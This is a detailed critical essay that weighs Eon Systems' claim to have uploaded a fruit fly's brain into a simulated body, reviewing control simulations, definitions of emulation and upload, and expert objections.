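The two methods can overlap, since a program can earn its reward by matching recorded movements. But the accounts also differ on how the brain and body were connected. Eon's team wrote that they chose the connection by hand, and mentioned reinforcement learning as a possible alternative. Their account deserves more weight because they built the system and were specific about this, though nobody outside Eon can confirm it without the code. The difference matters because a learned connection could compensate for faults in the brain model, or even for using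 the wrong brain.

NeuroMechFly's standard walking controller does not fit either account very well. It replays recorded steps on a timetable, with a few rules for difficult ground. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg et al., 2025), which describes the rival fly body that Eon did not use, calls the controller "heuristically designed", meaning that its makers worked out sensible rules themselves. Eon may have trained a new version, or it may be using "trained" loosely for a controller built from recordings of a real fly.

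Eon made a bolder claim on the front page of its website: "No hand-coded behaviors. Just brain structure producing brain function." This is partly true. From what Eon has described, the program contains no direct instruction to groom when there is dust. The dust signal has to pass through the simulated wiring to reach aDN1, and it probably wouldn't get there if the wiring map were badly wrong.

The claim "No hand-coded behaviors" is false as a description of the fly in the video, and Eon's own technical post contradicts it. The EPFL team chose the walking controller's tripod pattern, its default stepping rate and its rules for a trapped leg. Eon's team chose which neurons trigger grooming or turning and how strongly they affect the body. Replacing some of these hand-coded parts with a trained controller would not make the claim true, because the controller's skill would then come from recordings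 of walking flies and not from the structure of a brain.

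## Control simulations: would another brain have moved the body as well?

So much of the simulated fly's movement comes from the software in its body that a different brain model might have produced much the same video. Researchers usually test this by running a control, with a wrong brain, a scrambled brain or no brain at all. If the fly still walks, cleans itself and eats, its behaviour is no evidence that the brain model is right.

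The strength of such evidence is a ratio:

P(behaviour | right brain) / P(behaviour | wrong brain)

Suppose the right wiring produces the behaviour in 95% of runs. If scrambled wiring produces it in 90%, the ratio is about 1.06, and seeing the behaviour is only weak evidence that the wiring is right. If scrambled wiring produces it in 1%, the ratio is 95, and the evidence is much stronger. Eon has published no such control for its embodied fly, so nobody outside the company knows how often scrambled wiring would produce the same behaviour. Other researchers have run controls on virtual flies, and their results depend heavily on how they connected the brain to the body.

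### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues gave a virtual fly the nervous system of a roundworm. According to The Transmitter, they had begun the work in December 2025, and Bing Wen Brunton hurried to finish the preprint after seeing Eon's video. The preprint appeared about two weeks after Eon's announcement.

Their worm model has 302 neurons. As in Shiu's fly model, synapse counts set the strength of each connection and transmitters set its sign, but activity varies smoothly because most worm neurons do not spike. The body is the one Janelia and DeepMind researchers built, not NeuroMechFly. Its 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing. The program mixes these readings at random and sends the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether they normally detect touch or chemicals.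 Activity then spreads through the worm's wiring to its motor neurons.

A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, turns that activity into leg movements. It compresses the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers and expands those into commands for the 42 actuators in the legs. The team kept the worm's wiring and the random sensory connections fixed and trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the joint movements of real walking flies.

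The fly walked with very realistic joint angles and coordination between its legs. Yet a worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and her colleagues concluded that a model can behave realistically without being biologically realistic, and that we can learn nothing about worms or flies from their own model.

The worm's network probably works because it receives feedback from the body. As the legs repeat their cycle, the sensor readings repeat too, and so does the activity of the worm's neurons. The decoder can use that activity to work out where each leg is in its stride. Brunton's team suspected that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, since all the learning takes place in the decoder.

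*The digital sphinx* did not test whether another brain would have moved the body as well, and this is the main complaint in the three anonymous reviews that *eLife* published with it. One reviewer asked the team to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome, or some other simple system. Without those runs, the experiment shows that one wrong brain, the worm's, can move the body, but it doesn't show that any brain can.

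The worm's connectome may also be better suited to walking than it seems. Two reviewers suggested that the decoder may have drawn on circuits that generate rhythms, since worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side and walking is rhythmic too. One of them doubted that a worm's connectome would be as easy to adapt to visual navigation. One could test the rhythm explanation by cutting the feedback from the legs and checking whether the worm network keeps oscillating.

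The same reviewer asked what the team would have done if they had used a fly's brain and connected its senses correctly. The team knew from the start that the sphinx was absurd. With a plausible brain, they would have needed some way other than realistic walking to tell whether the model was meaningful.

### How far the sphinx applies to Eon's fly

The sphinx's decoder learned to use whatever activity it received. Eon says its team connected the fly's brain and body by hand. If so, the fly has no decoder that learns. When the grooming neuron aDN1 stays silent, the fly does not groom, and no training process can find another signal to replace it. The sphinx would be a close parallel only if The Transmitter were right that Eon trained the connection.

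A scrambled brain would therefore probably ruin Eon's demonstration. Shuffling the weights in Shiu's model almost always silenced MN9, the motor neuron that Eon reads as the command to feed. Muñoz Arias found the same with both of the newer maps when he shuffled connections across the whole nervous system. With such a brain, Eon's fly could walk over sugar without ever eating. Using a worm's brain would require new choices about which neurons to read, because it has no MN9 or aDN1.

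Walking is much easier to get from the wrong brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia who worked on the rival virtual fly, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might generate a walking fly. He added that nobody can tell whether Eon's model is more accurate than a random network, because the company has not published the details. He is almost certainly right about the gait, because NeuroMechFly's standard controller takes only two numbers, and any two positive ones make it step forward.

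The Carboncopies Foundation extends the point to everything the simulated fly does, arguing that the body smooths out noisy or badly timed signals, so even a random number generator's output could pass for fly behaviour. This is less convincing for grooming and feeding, because a random generator would sometimes make the fly clean itself when there was no dust and extend its proboscis over bare sand. But a viewer might not notice the mistimed grooming, because the dust is fictional.

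### Replacing the brain with three rules

Preserving Hope offers a three-line script, with one rule each for dust, sugar and walking, and argues that the video "would look much the same" if this script replaced the brain model.

The arena simplifies what the script has to do. The Carboncopies Foundation calls it "railroaded", meaning that the fly may meet its cues one at a time, with only one correct action at each step. If so, the brain model never has to choose between competing needs.

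The script would miss any food that was not straight ahead, whereas Eon's fly turns in response to taste. A fourth rule, turning the fly towards the side with the stronger taste, would fix this. Wang-Chen and colleagues had already steered NeuroMechFly towards smells with a program about as complex.

Eon could reply that whoever writes a script has to know in advance how the fly should respond, while nobody wrote "dust leads to grooming" into the brain model. That is a real difference in how the system works inside, but the video shows only what the fly does.

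The script would imitate a living fly in this arena about as well as it imitates Eon's, but that wouldn't mean the living fly's brain was idle. The argument therefore shows that the task is too easy to distinguish a good brain model from a trivial program, not that the brain model contributes nothing. A harder arena might offer patches of sugar mixed with different amounts of something bitter. Whoever writes the script would have to look up or guess how much bitterness cancels how much sugar, while the brain model already produces a prediction that researchers could compare with real flies.

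### Virtual flies with trained networks

The Janelia and DeepMind fly can do far more physically than Eon's fly, without any connectome. Vaxenburg and colleagues posted the work as a preprint in March 2024 and published it in *Nature* in 2025. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024) describes a body with 67 parts and 102 ways to move, controlled by artificial neural networks trained on recordings of real flies. Given a command such as "walk at 2 cm per second and turn left", a network computes the movements. It can also fly straight at 30 cm per second, swerve away from a threat and steer by sight in the air.

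In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a connectome into the same body and ran the kind of control simulation that Brunton's reviewers wanted. Their system, FlyGM, is an artificial neural network wired according to the FlyWire map. Each neuron's state is 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At each step, the neuron adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by synapse count and sign, and a trained rule calculates its new state. The team also trained the parts that feed in the body's sensations and turn the output neurons' states into movements. FlyGM first learned to imitate Vaxenburg's walking network, which has no connectome, and then improved through reinforcement learning.

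The team trained three other networks in the same way. One was the fly's connectome with its connections shuffled so that every neuron kept the same number of inputs and outputs. Another was a completely random network of the same size. The last was an ordinary layered network with more adjustable parameters than FlyGM. The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the direction the fly faced.

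| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at about 230° per second | Turning at about 400° per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome (FlyGM) | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The shuffled brain could still steer the body, but its errors were about 40% to 60% larger than the real connectome's. Measuring how well the fly walks reveals the advantage of the real wiring, which checking only whether it walks would miss. Brunton's team may therefore have been too quick to assume that a random network would match their worm.

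The comparison is flawed because FlyGM's connections had signs and strengths, while those in the shuffled and random networks did not. When Jin's team removed the signs and strengths from the real connectome, its error at the sharper turn rose from 8.29 to 11.00 degrees, still lower than the shuffled network's. When they also removed the trained properties of individual neurons, the error rose to 13.23 degrees, and the advantage over the shuffled network became smaller than the variation between training runs.

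Success at walking is also weak evidence that the model has the biology right. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, although it is usually inhibitory in flies, and FlyGM still walked well. Training can evidently compensate for many synapses having the wrong sign, whereas in Shiu's untrained model the same change stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding.

### A rhythm from the wiring itself

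Pugliese and colleagues simulated the nerve cord in work released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. In their simulation, the wiring produces part of the movement without a trained decoder. According to Muñoz Arias's summary, they found a central pattern generator for walking in four datasets. Such a generator is a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythm. Abe and John Tuthill, who also worked on the sphinx, are co-authors, so the critics of trained interfaces have been developing an alternative to them.

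Muñoz Arias used this model to find the single-leg rhythms in the two newer maps, and he ran controls on them. At the settings he used for the comparison, an average of 4.75 of the six leg circuits oscillated. When he kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs, the average fell to 0.25 or less. When he instead swapped partners only between cells of the same type in the same leg segment, between 1.25 and 5.25 circuits oscillated, depending on the shuffle. The rhythm therefore depends strongly on connection strengths and much less on which individual cells within a type the connections join.

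This is better evidence about wiring than anything in Eon's video, because the wrong connections visibly fail. It is much less impressive to watch, though, because the legs do not coordinate.

### Was Eon first?

Wissner-Gross claimed the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviours. FlyGM is the most serious rival to that claim. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* described an earlier version of FlyGM at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, months before Eon's video. That version used the whole FlyWire connectome to make a physics-simulated body start walking, walk straight and turn.

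Whether that counts against Eon depends on what "emulation" means. FlyGM's neurons do not spike, and the team trained their properties to produce the behaviour, so it is reasonable not to call it an emulation. Eon's brain model has spiking neurons and no training, and the video shows several kinds of behaviour, while the 2025 system only walked. But Shiu's model neurons are all identical and have no shape, so anyone who excludes FlyGM for being unlike a real brain needs to explain why Shiu's model is close enough.

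Two earlier fly simulations don't contradict Eon's claim to be first, because Vaxenburg's has no connectome and Pugliese's covers only the nerve cord. But by 2024, worm modellers had connected a simulated nervous system of about 300 neurons to a simulated body and environment, in work that Jin and colleagues cite.

Preserving Hope suggests that nobody would have objected if Eon had claimed "the first integration of connectome-constrained brain and body models" into a closed loop. Even that claim looks too broad, because it also describes the 2025 version of FlyGM and Wang-Chen's fly, which used a connectome-based visual system to follow another fly. A safer claim is that Eon was first to show an untrained, spiking model of a whole fly brain selecting among walking, grooming and feeding in a simulated body.

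### Attempts to reproduce the demonstration

Outsiders cannot run control simulations on Eon's fly without the code that joins its brain to its body. One reviewer of the sphinx paper noted that Brunton's team had to argue against "an undefined target" because Eon had not released code or a paper. In November 2026, Muñoz Arias still cited only Eon's web page for the demonstration.

*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild Eon's simulation on a laptop. The hobbyist reports finding an early version of Eon's code for the brain alone and connecting it to NeuroMechFly in about three days. The fly moved forward in a "hop-shuffle" and turned slightly left. When it tried to groom, its forelegs flailed.

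The program was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that triggers forward walking, although the author first thought the fly was walking because it tasted sugar. The author believes Eon's demonstration also stimulates P9. Eon's post does not mention P9 and names oDN1 as the neuron for forward speed, so the early code may differ from the version behind the video. If the author is right, Eon's fly walks because of a setting in the program, not because of anything it tastes.

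The author had a brain model and a body but had to improvise the step from neural activity to leg positions, and the grooming failed at that step. Eon has not released its polished version of this step.

### Controls that would test Eon's fly

A shuffled brain is the obvious control, but it can mislead. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, John Minnick and colleagues ran the newer female map in NeuroMechFly and let it search for 32 sources of odour. The fly reached an average of 30.25. With shuffled wiring it reached 5.80, and a random walk reached 2.20. This looks like excellent evidence for the wiring. (A simple program that knew where the sources were and walked straight at them reached 29 when walls stopped it.)

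However, the researchers acknowledge that the steering came from a rule they had written. The rule compared the odour on the two sides and multiplied the difference by a single number from the brain model, which represented how attractive the odour was. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system, though the fly in his version reached only 22.8 sources. When he switched the rule off, the fly did no better than a random walk. Shuffling the brain had ruined the navigation by shrinking the brain model's number. When he left the rule on and fixed that number at 1, the fly reached 23.5 sources with the real brain, 22.9 with the shuffled brain, and 24.8 with a brain missing its centre for learning about smells.

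Eon's interface could produce the same illusion. If a shuffled brain stops the fly from grooming, that would confirm only that activity no longer reaches aDN1, not that the wiring controls when grooming stops or how the fly chooses between grooming and feeding. Eon would need to try several replacements for the brain model.

| Replacement for the brain model | What it would mean if the fly behaved just as well |
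|---|---|
| Commands recorded in an earlier run, replayed from a new starting position | The fly does not need its senses |
| Random commands at the usual average rates | The timing of commands does not matter |
| The rule script, with steering added | The task is too easy to need a brain model |
| Wiring shuffled across the whole brain | The behaviour comes from the interface and the body |
| Wiring shuffled only within each cell type | The fly needs the right types of connection, but not the exact partners |
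| Synapse counts shuffled among each neuron's outputs | The strengths of connections do not matter |

Muñoz Arias also tested his own fly, which had no odour rule, in the same search. Using the female map, it found 5.0 of the 32 sources, more than a random walk or a shuffled brain. But a replay of its recorded commands from a different starting position found 4.4, which was not significantly different. The fly's path happened to cover the search area well, and the fly was not following the smell.

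His results suggest how the last two controls in the table would turn out for feeding. In the male map, MN9 fired 51 times a second with the real wiring, 51 to 54 times with wiring shuffled within cell types, and at most four times with shuffled synapse counts. If the same holds for FlyWire, Eon's fly would eat just as readily with many of its individual connections reassigned, so its feeding is poor evidence that the model has captured one particular fly.

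Researchers could also shuffle the connections while preserving other features of the brain. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares a connectome with randomised networks that keep the distribution of connection lengths, either overall or for each neuron. Such a control would test whether a behaviour depends on connections between specific neurons or only on the tendency of neurons to connect to others nearby.

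Eon would need to test more than one shuffled network, because a single one might fail or succeed by luck. If the real wiring were no better than *n* shuffled versions, it would still rank best or worst with probability 2/(*n* + 1). That probability is one in three with five shuffles and falls to 5% with 39. Eon's team also chose the interface settings for a fly with the real wiring, so to give each shuffled brain the same chance to succeed, they should readjust the settings for it just as carefully.

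## Whether it is an emulation or an upload: definitions and expert judgement

Andregg called the simulated fly an uploaded animal, Wissner-Gross called its brain an emulation, and Shiu prefers to call it an embodied model. These terms imply different claims, which need different evidence.

### Model, simulation, emulation, upload

A model is any simplified description that helps people explain or predict something, so Eon's fly is a model. The most careful definitions of "simulation" and "emulation" are in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field that appeared five months before Eon's video. Its definitions follow a 2008 roadmap by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who now advises Eon. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does this by implementing the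 same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons".

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the project, described emulation as "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior".

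The Carboncopies Foundation defines emulation in much the same way but adds that every emulation has a purpose, which determines what it has to copy. For example, a Commodore 64 emulator recreates the computer's instruction set and timing well enough to run its software, but it doesn't need the original chips. Likewise, a brain emulation built to predict which neurons trigger feeding could leave out much that a person would want preserved in a copy of their own mind.

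"Upload" adds a claim about identity. Preserving Hope compares uploading a brain to uploading a photo, where the file on the computer is the photo. By that standard, an uploaded fly should do whatever the original would have done, even in situations the original never encountered. A program could therefore emulate fruit flies in general without being an upload of any particular fly.

### The minimum for an emulation

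The web edition of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". A model that meets them is only a candidate. How faithful it is depends separately on how well its predictions match the living animal.

These requirements come partly from people with ties to Eon. Shiu, one of the report's five authors, declares in it that he holds equity in Eon, and Andregg is listed as a contributor.

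| Requirement | Eon's fly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of the brain's neurons | 127,400 or about 140,000, depending on the version of the map | Passes with the newer version, borderline with the older |
| Accurate wiring at the level of synapses | Nearly all strong connections, but under half of the detected synapses and no electrical ones | Unclear |
| A diversity of cell types | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons that are otherwise identical | Probably fails |
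| Point neurons or something more detailed | Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are point neurons | Passes |
| The timescale of spiking | Milliseconds in the brain model, 15 ms between brain and body | Passes for the brain |

The full report requires a "whole brain" model to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons, while the web edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. Shiu's published model has 127,400 neurons, or 91.5% of those in the finished FlyWire map, so it meets only the full report's threshold. If Eon used the roughly 140,000 neurons mentioned in its technical post, its model meets both thresholds. The missing nerve cord doesn't affect this result, because the thresholds apply only to the brain.

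The most accurate level for wiring on Zanichelli and colleagues' scale is a complete connectome with "verified synaptic connections". There was no such connectome for an adult fly in March 2026, and there still isn't. Whether FlyWire is accurate enough depends on how much its missing weak connections matter, which is still unknown.

Cell types are the weakest point. The report's scale starts with models that have no cell types, followed by models that distinguish only excitatory from inhibitory neurons, and then models with "some cell type diversity". Shiu's model belongs in the second group. Each of its neurons has its own wiring, but wiring is a separate requirement. Lappalainen's experiments suggest that differences between cell types matter, since the visual model predicted real neurons poorly when its cells had to share properties.

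Eon's fly does contain that visual model, whose cell types differ from one another. But the model's neurons do not spike, which places it below point-neuron models on the same scale, and the model hardly affects what the fly does.

A lenient judge could therefore call Eon's brain model a minimal emulation. The five requirements leave out learning and neuromodulation, so the fly's inability to form long-term memories doesn't disqualify it. The same project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), is stricter. It describes emulation models as also replicating "how connections change over time", and the connections in Eon's fly never change.

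Shiu, the lead author of Eon's brain model, and his co-authors evidently did not think that anyone had emulated a fly by 2025. Their report's list of possible projects includes a roadmap for "a compelling emulation of the fly" and a fly brain model in which every neuron is active at least at its natural resting rate, which they note nobody had built. Five months after the report, Shiu's chief executive at Eon announced an upload. In May 2026, two months after Eon's video, the Allen Institute, where one of the co-authors works, estimated that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish would take three to eight years.

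### Why agreement inside the brain counts for more

The five requirements concern how to build a model. Meeting them does not show that the model works like a fly, and neither does success at a task. The Carboncopies Foundation gives the example of a digital display that shows the right time because someone is feeding it a list of times. One has to look at the mechanism to find out whether the display is a clock.

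Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Recording whether the simulated fly was walking, grooming or feeding in each 15-millisecond cycle would give 4,000 entries per minute of video, nearly all identical to the one before. The brain model has 14.7 million connections, so a vast number of differently wired brains would fit that record equally well. Recordings from thousands of neurons would rule out far more of them. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly argue that the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

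How a model produces behaviour matters because people want to use emulations to predict what happens in situations nobody has tested yet, such as the effect of a new drug. Reaching food is evidence only that the model can reach food, but if it does so through the same chain of events as a living fly, there is some reason to trust it in untested situations too.

Matching recordings is not enough, though. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a program trained on about 1.4 hours of recordings from some 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish's brain to predict how the activity would continue. It has no wiring map or body and does not model how the senses affect the brain, so it would not be an emulation however accurate it became. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to activate or silence the same neurons in the model and the animal and compare what happens. Shiu's team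 ran such tests for feeding and grooming in 2024, and those experiments are still the best argument for calling Eon's brain model an emulation.

### Tests that critics propose

One good test uses the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity tracks which way the fly is facing. Mineault explains that the connections in the ring make the activity move as the fly turns. Researchers could rotate the simulated fly and see whether a patch of activity moves around the ring by a matching amount and stays there when the rotation stops. The walking software could not produce this result on its own because it has no compass.

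Kakaria and de Bivort's model of the compass suggests that simple spiking neurons can pass such a test, but they gave their neurons background input that Shiu's model lacks. Eon's fly may also have no sense that could signal its turns to the compass. The inputs Eon describes for the demonstration are taste, touch on the antennae, and vision, which has little influence. Eon has not reported any test of the compass.

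The Carboncopies Foundation also asks whether the digital fly's behaviour changes with its internal state, as a living fly's does. For example, Zanichelli and colleagues write that hungry flies often choose cooler places than well-fed flies do, and that isolation can make flies more aggressive. Eon's fly would fail this test because its brain model has no such states.

The Asterisk article *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* sets out a related test for simulated worms. The simulated animal should react to a poke or a light as the real one would, and it should not become less lifelike over time. Eon's fly has no escape response to threats. It would probably also do badly over longer periods, since a living fly behaves differently after an hour of eating than when it has just found the food.

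To show that Eon had uploaded one particular fly, researchers would need to find something of that fly's own in the simulation, such as a memory or a habit. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that these preferences last for days. But researchers have to measure a fly's habits before cutting up its brain. Bates and Phelps's team did so for the fly behind the newer female map. There seems to be no such record for the FlyWire fly, so even a perfect emulation built from the FlyWire map could not be checked against the animal it came from.

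The most demanding proposal is to compare the model's activity with that of a living brain, neuron by neuron. Nobody can yet do this for a whole fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no team has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. Flies are especially difficult because the air-filled tubes that bring oxygen to the brain scatter light. One method records most of the brain about 100 times a second but cannot distinguish single cells. Another distinguishes them, but only in the upper third of the brain and at 8 to 12 times a second. Both require researchers to hold the fly's head still.

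A rougher comparison is possible now, and Shiu's model would do badly in it because it produces no spikes at rest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the oxygen a resting fly's brain consumes that its neurons can average at most about four spikes a second, or up to 560,000 across the brain. The true number is probably lower because the estimate ignores the brain's other energy costs.

Better data may come from recording and mapping the same fly's brain. The cell bodies of a fly's neurons form a rind around the brain, so researchers could record many of them with a microscope without imaging deep tissue. They could then map that brain and identify the recorded cells.

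### What the experts said

Robert Hart interviewed three scientists and two philosophers for the March 2026 Verge article that TechYes copied. None endorsed the claim that Eon had uploaded an animal, but their reasons differed.

Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a systems neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, mainly objected to the lack of evidence. He said the first posts had "obscured critical" details, and that the technical post came late and was still not enough to validate the claims. He would have expected a report with the software, code and simulation environments, so that others could reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, a co-author of the 2024 paper on the brain model, said that Eon had "under-delivered" and that its claim of a real uploaded animal was not credible.

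Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Hart that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain, because its model had the connections between cells but not details such as neurotransmitters or the strength of connections. His criticism about neurotransmitters is too harsh, since Shiu's model uses predicted transmitters and most of the predictions are right. His criticism about strength is more justified, since the model only estimates it by counting synapses.

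The angriest response came from Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long argued for preserving brains so that people might one day upload them. In a statement on X, he called the video misleading and accused Eon of claiming a success that fly researchers have not yet achieved, in the hope of raising money. He thinks a true upload of a fly is years to decades away, mainly because researchers lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically. He says a genuine upload may come with a video much like Eon's, but he expects all of the upload's 100,000 or more neurons to behave as they would in a real fly doing the same things.

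Hayworth's accusation about Eon's motives is his own inference. His scientific point agrees with the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, who list both him and Andregg as contributors. It also agrees with Srinivas Turaga, who told The Transmitter that connectome models leave out the biophysical properties of neurons and the chemicals that modulate their signals. In September 2026, Mineault was still telling his readers that "we have not uploaded flies". He called it "a research-grade problem" to make a full loop from sensation to movement work through an intact connectome.

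The two philosophers questioned the phrase "uploaded animal". Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics told Hart that nobody should ever use it, because Eon is aiming for whole-brain emulation, which leaves out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland of the University of Cambridge was slightly more generous, saying that because a fly's biology matters to its behaviour, "at best they've uploaded some of the fly's mind" and thereby some of the fly.

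These objections would apply equally to a perfect emulation of a fly's brain, so they don't help judge how good Eon's is. They also depend on a view of what an animal is. Someone who thinks an animal is essentially its mind could accept a perfect brain emulation as the same fly. But Hart objects that Eon could run ten thousand copies of its program, and they could not all be the one fly whose brain was imaged under the microscope.

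### A composite of several flies

Hart also points out that the simulated fly combines data from several animals. The main brain model, the visual model, the body shape and NeuroMechFly's standard walking steps all come from different flies. That makes at least four animals, not counting the many flies whose neurons supplied the transmitter labels and the neuron model's settings.

Mixing sources is normal and often useful in a model of flies in general, but it is awkward for an upload because it is unclear which fly Eon uploaded. Eon's best answer would be that only the brain matters and that the body is a kind of prosthesis, since a person with an artificial leg is still the same person.

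That answer would work better if the brain model had kept what was individual about its fly. But the map and the model are worst at recording the details most likely to distinguish one fly from another, such as weak connections and the exact strength of each synapse.

### Levels of upload

Andregg stood by the claim but added caveats when Hart took the experts' criticism back to him. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he said, and described "different levels" of upload. He called the fly a minimum viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest working version of a product. He also said nobody yet knows how much biology an upload has to include, and that reaching the level people may want for themselves will take a lot more work.

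Preserving Hope replies that if a model built on a wiring map counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's brain model was already one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body, and so are Lappalainen's visual model and any other neuroscience model that uses anatomical wiring. The word "upload" would then no longer distinguish what the field is trying to achieve from what it has been doing for years.

Andregg could accept this and say that the 2024 model was a low-level upload. That would be consistent, but then the upload would not be what was new in March 2026.

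He is right that faithfulness comes in degrees, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues' scales have several steps. A rough copy of a fly's brain might still be a copy of that fly, just as a blurred photograph of someone is still a photograph of that person. But a drawing of a typical face doesn't become a picture of a particular person when the artist adds detail. To call its fly a low-level upload, Eon would need to show that the model is closer to a rough copy of one particular fly than to a model of a typical fly, and it cannot do so without a record of the original animal's habits. The Carboncopies Foundation likewise calls a system without an individual's memories or synaptic weights "a generic model, not an upload".

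Shiu's own suggestions are easier to defend. "Embodied model" describes the system accurately and implies nothing that Eon has not shown. "Digital twin" is less apt, because engineers usually use it for a model of one particular machine, such as a jet engine, that they keep updating with measurements from it. The mapped fly was dead before anyone built the model, so nobody can take more measurements from her.

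### Are simple neurons good enough?

Eon's most interesting defence is a scientific one from Andregg, who argues that the fly's success shows how much information "the architecture itself" captures, as opposed to the neuron model, and that this is good news for emulation in general. If he is right, crude neuron models may be good enough as long as the wiring is accurate, and nobody will need to measure every cell. This is plausible because errors in individual neurons may partly cancel out in a large network, much as errors in individual answers do in a large survey.

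The Carboncopies Foundation, one of the critics, agrees that it is worth finding out how much of a brain's behaviour its wiring can explain, and admits that nobody knows how much the missing chemistry matters. Zanichelli and colleagues, also critics, treat which biological details are necessary as a question that only experiments can answer.

The averaging argument is weaker for a fly, though, because many of its cell types have only one or a few neurons on each side of the brain. Eon reads the command to feed from MN9, a single motor neuron on each side. Errors can cancel out across the many neurons upstream, but not at MN9 itself, where the brain model's output controls the body. The evidence so far is also mixed, since models with uniform neurons have done well for feeding and grooming but badly for the visual system.

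### The value of a test platform

Eon Systems makes a more modest case in its technical post. The team hopes that the embodied fly will be a useful testbed for comparing ways of connecting brains to bodies, and that it will make the problem "concrete enough to improve". The 2025 report lists the lack of software that simulates a fly's nervous system and body together as one of the field's gaps. It also treats embodiment as a proper way to evaluate a brain model, provided that someone compares the resulting movements with those of the original animal.

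With such a platform, a researcher could add hunger to the brain model, or replace its uniform neurons with more realistic ones, and see whether the simulated fly behaves more like a real one. Its failures would show which missing detail to measure next. But for now, only Eon has the code to use its platform.

### Endorsements, hype and the promised framework

Praise for the video from famous people adds nothing to the evidence. Entrepreneur Bryan Johnson's "this is amazing", reported in the article that TechYes copied, and Elon Musk's "wow" were reactions to a short clip. Bates told Hart he understood that strong framing can help a company raise money.

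Several critics worry about what will happen to the field when the excitement fades. The Carboncopies Foundation compares Eon's announcement to the 1989 press conference where researchers promised limitless energy from cold fusion, which left a lasting stigma on that research. It wants claims of this size to appear in a peer-reviewed journal with open code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Eon, whose brain model passed peer review and has made correct predictions. It fits better with the claim that the fly was "uploaded", which Eon published without giving others a way to check it.

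After the release of the male fly map in 2026, hobbyists connected virtual fly brains to video games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, and some people used the craze to launch cryptocurrencies. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, but he was still pleased to see the public playing with real scientific data.

Eon said in its technical post that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads, which it would share in the "medium-term future" and open to comment. Such a framework could settle part of the argument, but Eon does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

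Andregg's talk of levels needs such a document, with a definition of each level, the measurements that would place a system on it, and the current fly's place among them. Eon could build on existing work. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. In their summary of 12 landmark simulations, they found strong modelling of connections but "limited behavioral validation". The Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to test methods of validation, and Shiu took part in its 2025 workshop on the subject.

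A company that writes its own scale will be tempted to rate its product too highly. Eon could reduce the suspicion that it has done this by publishing the levels and their pass marks before it announces its next animal, and by letting outsiders run the tests.

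## Philosophical argument: could the simulated fly feel anything?

In the thread that announced the upload, Andregg also wrote that Eon was working to give the fly "a rich environment, not just a test box", and that anyone who builds this technology has to care about the beings they create with it. He claimed then only that the fly might have experiences. When Hart later asked him about it for the Verge article that TechYes copied, he went further and said that Eon's researchers and their academic collaborators thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc."

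His reason does not support the conclusion. A smoke alarm detects smoke, but few people think it smells anything. *Insect Consciousness* points out that robots arguably know things about their surroundings and use that knowledge to navigate, whereas subjective experience has no specific functional definition. Sight is an especially weak example because Eon Systems had already called the fly's visual activity "decorative". The technical post does not mention consciousness.

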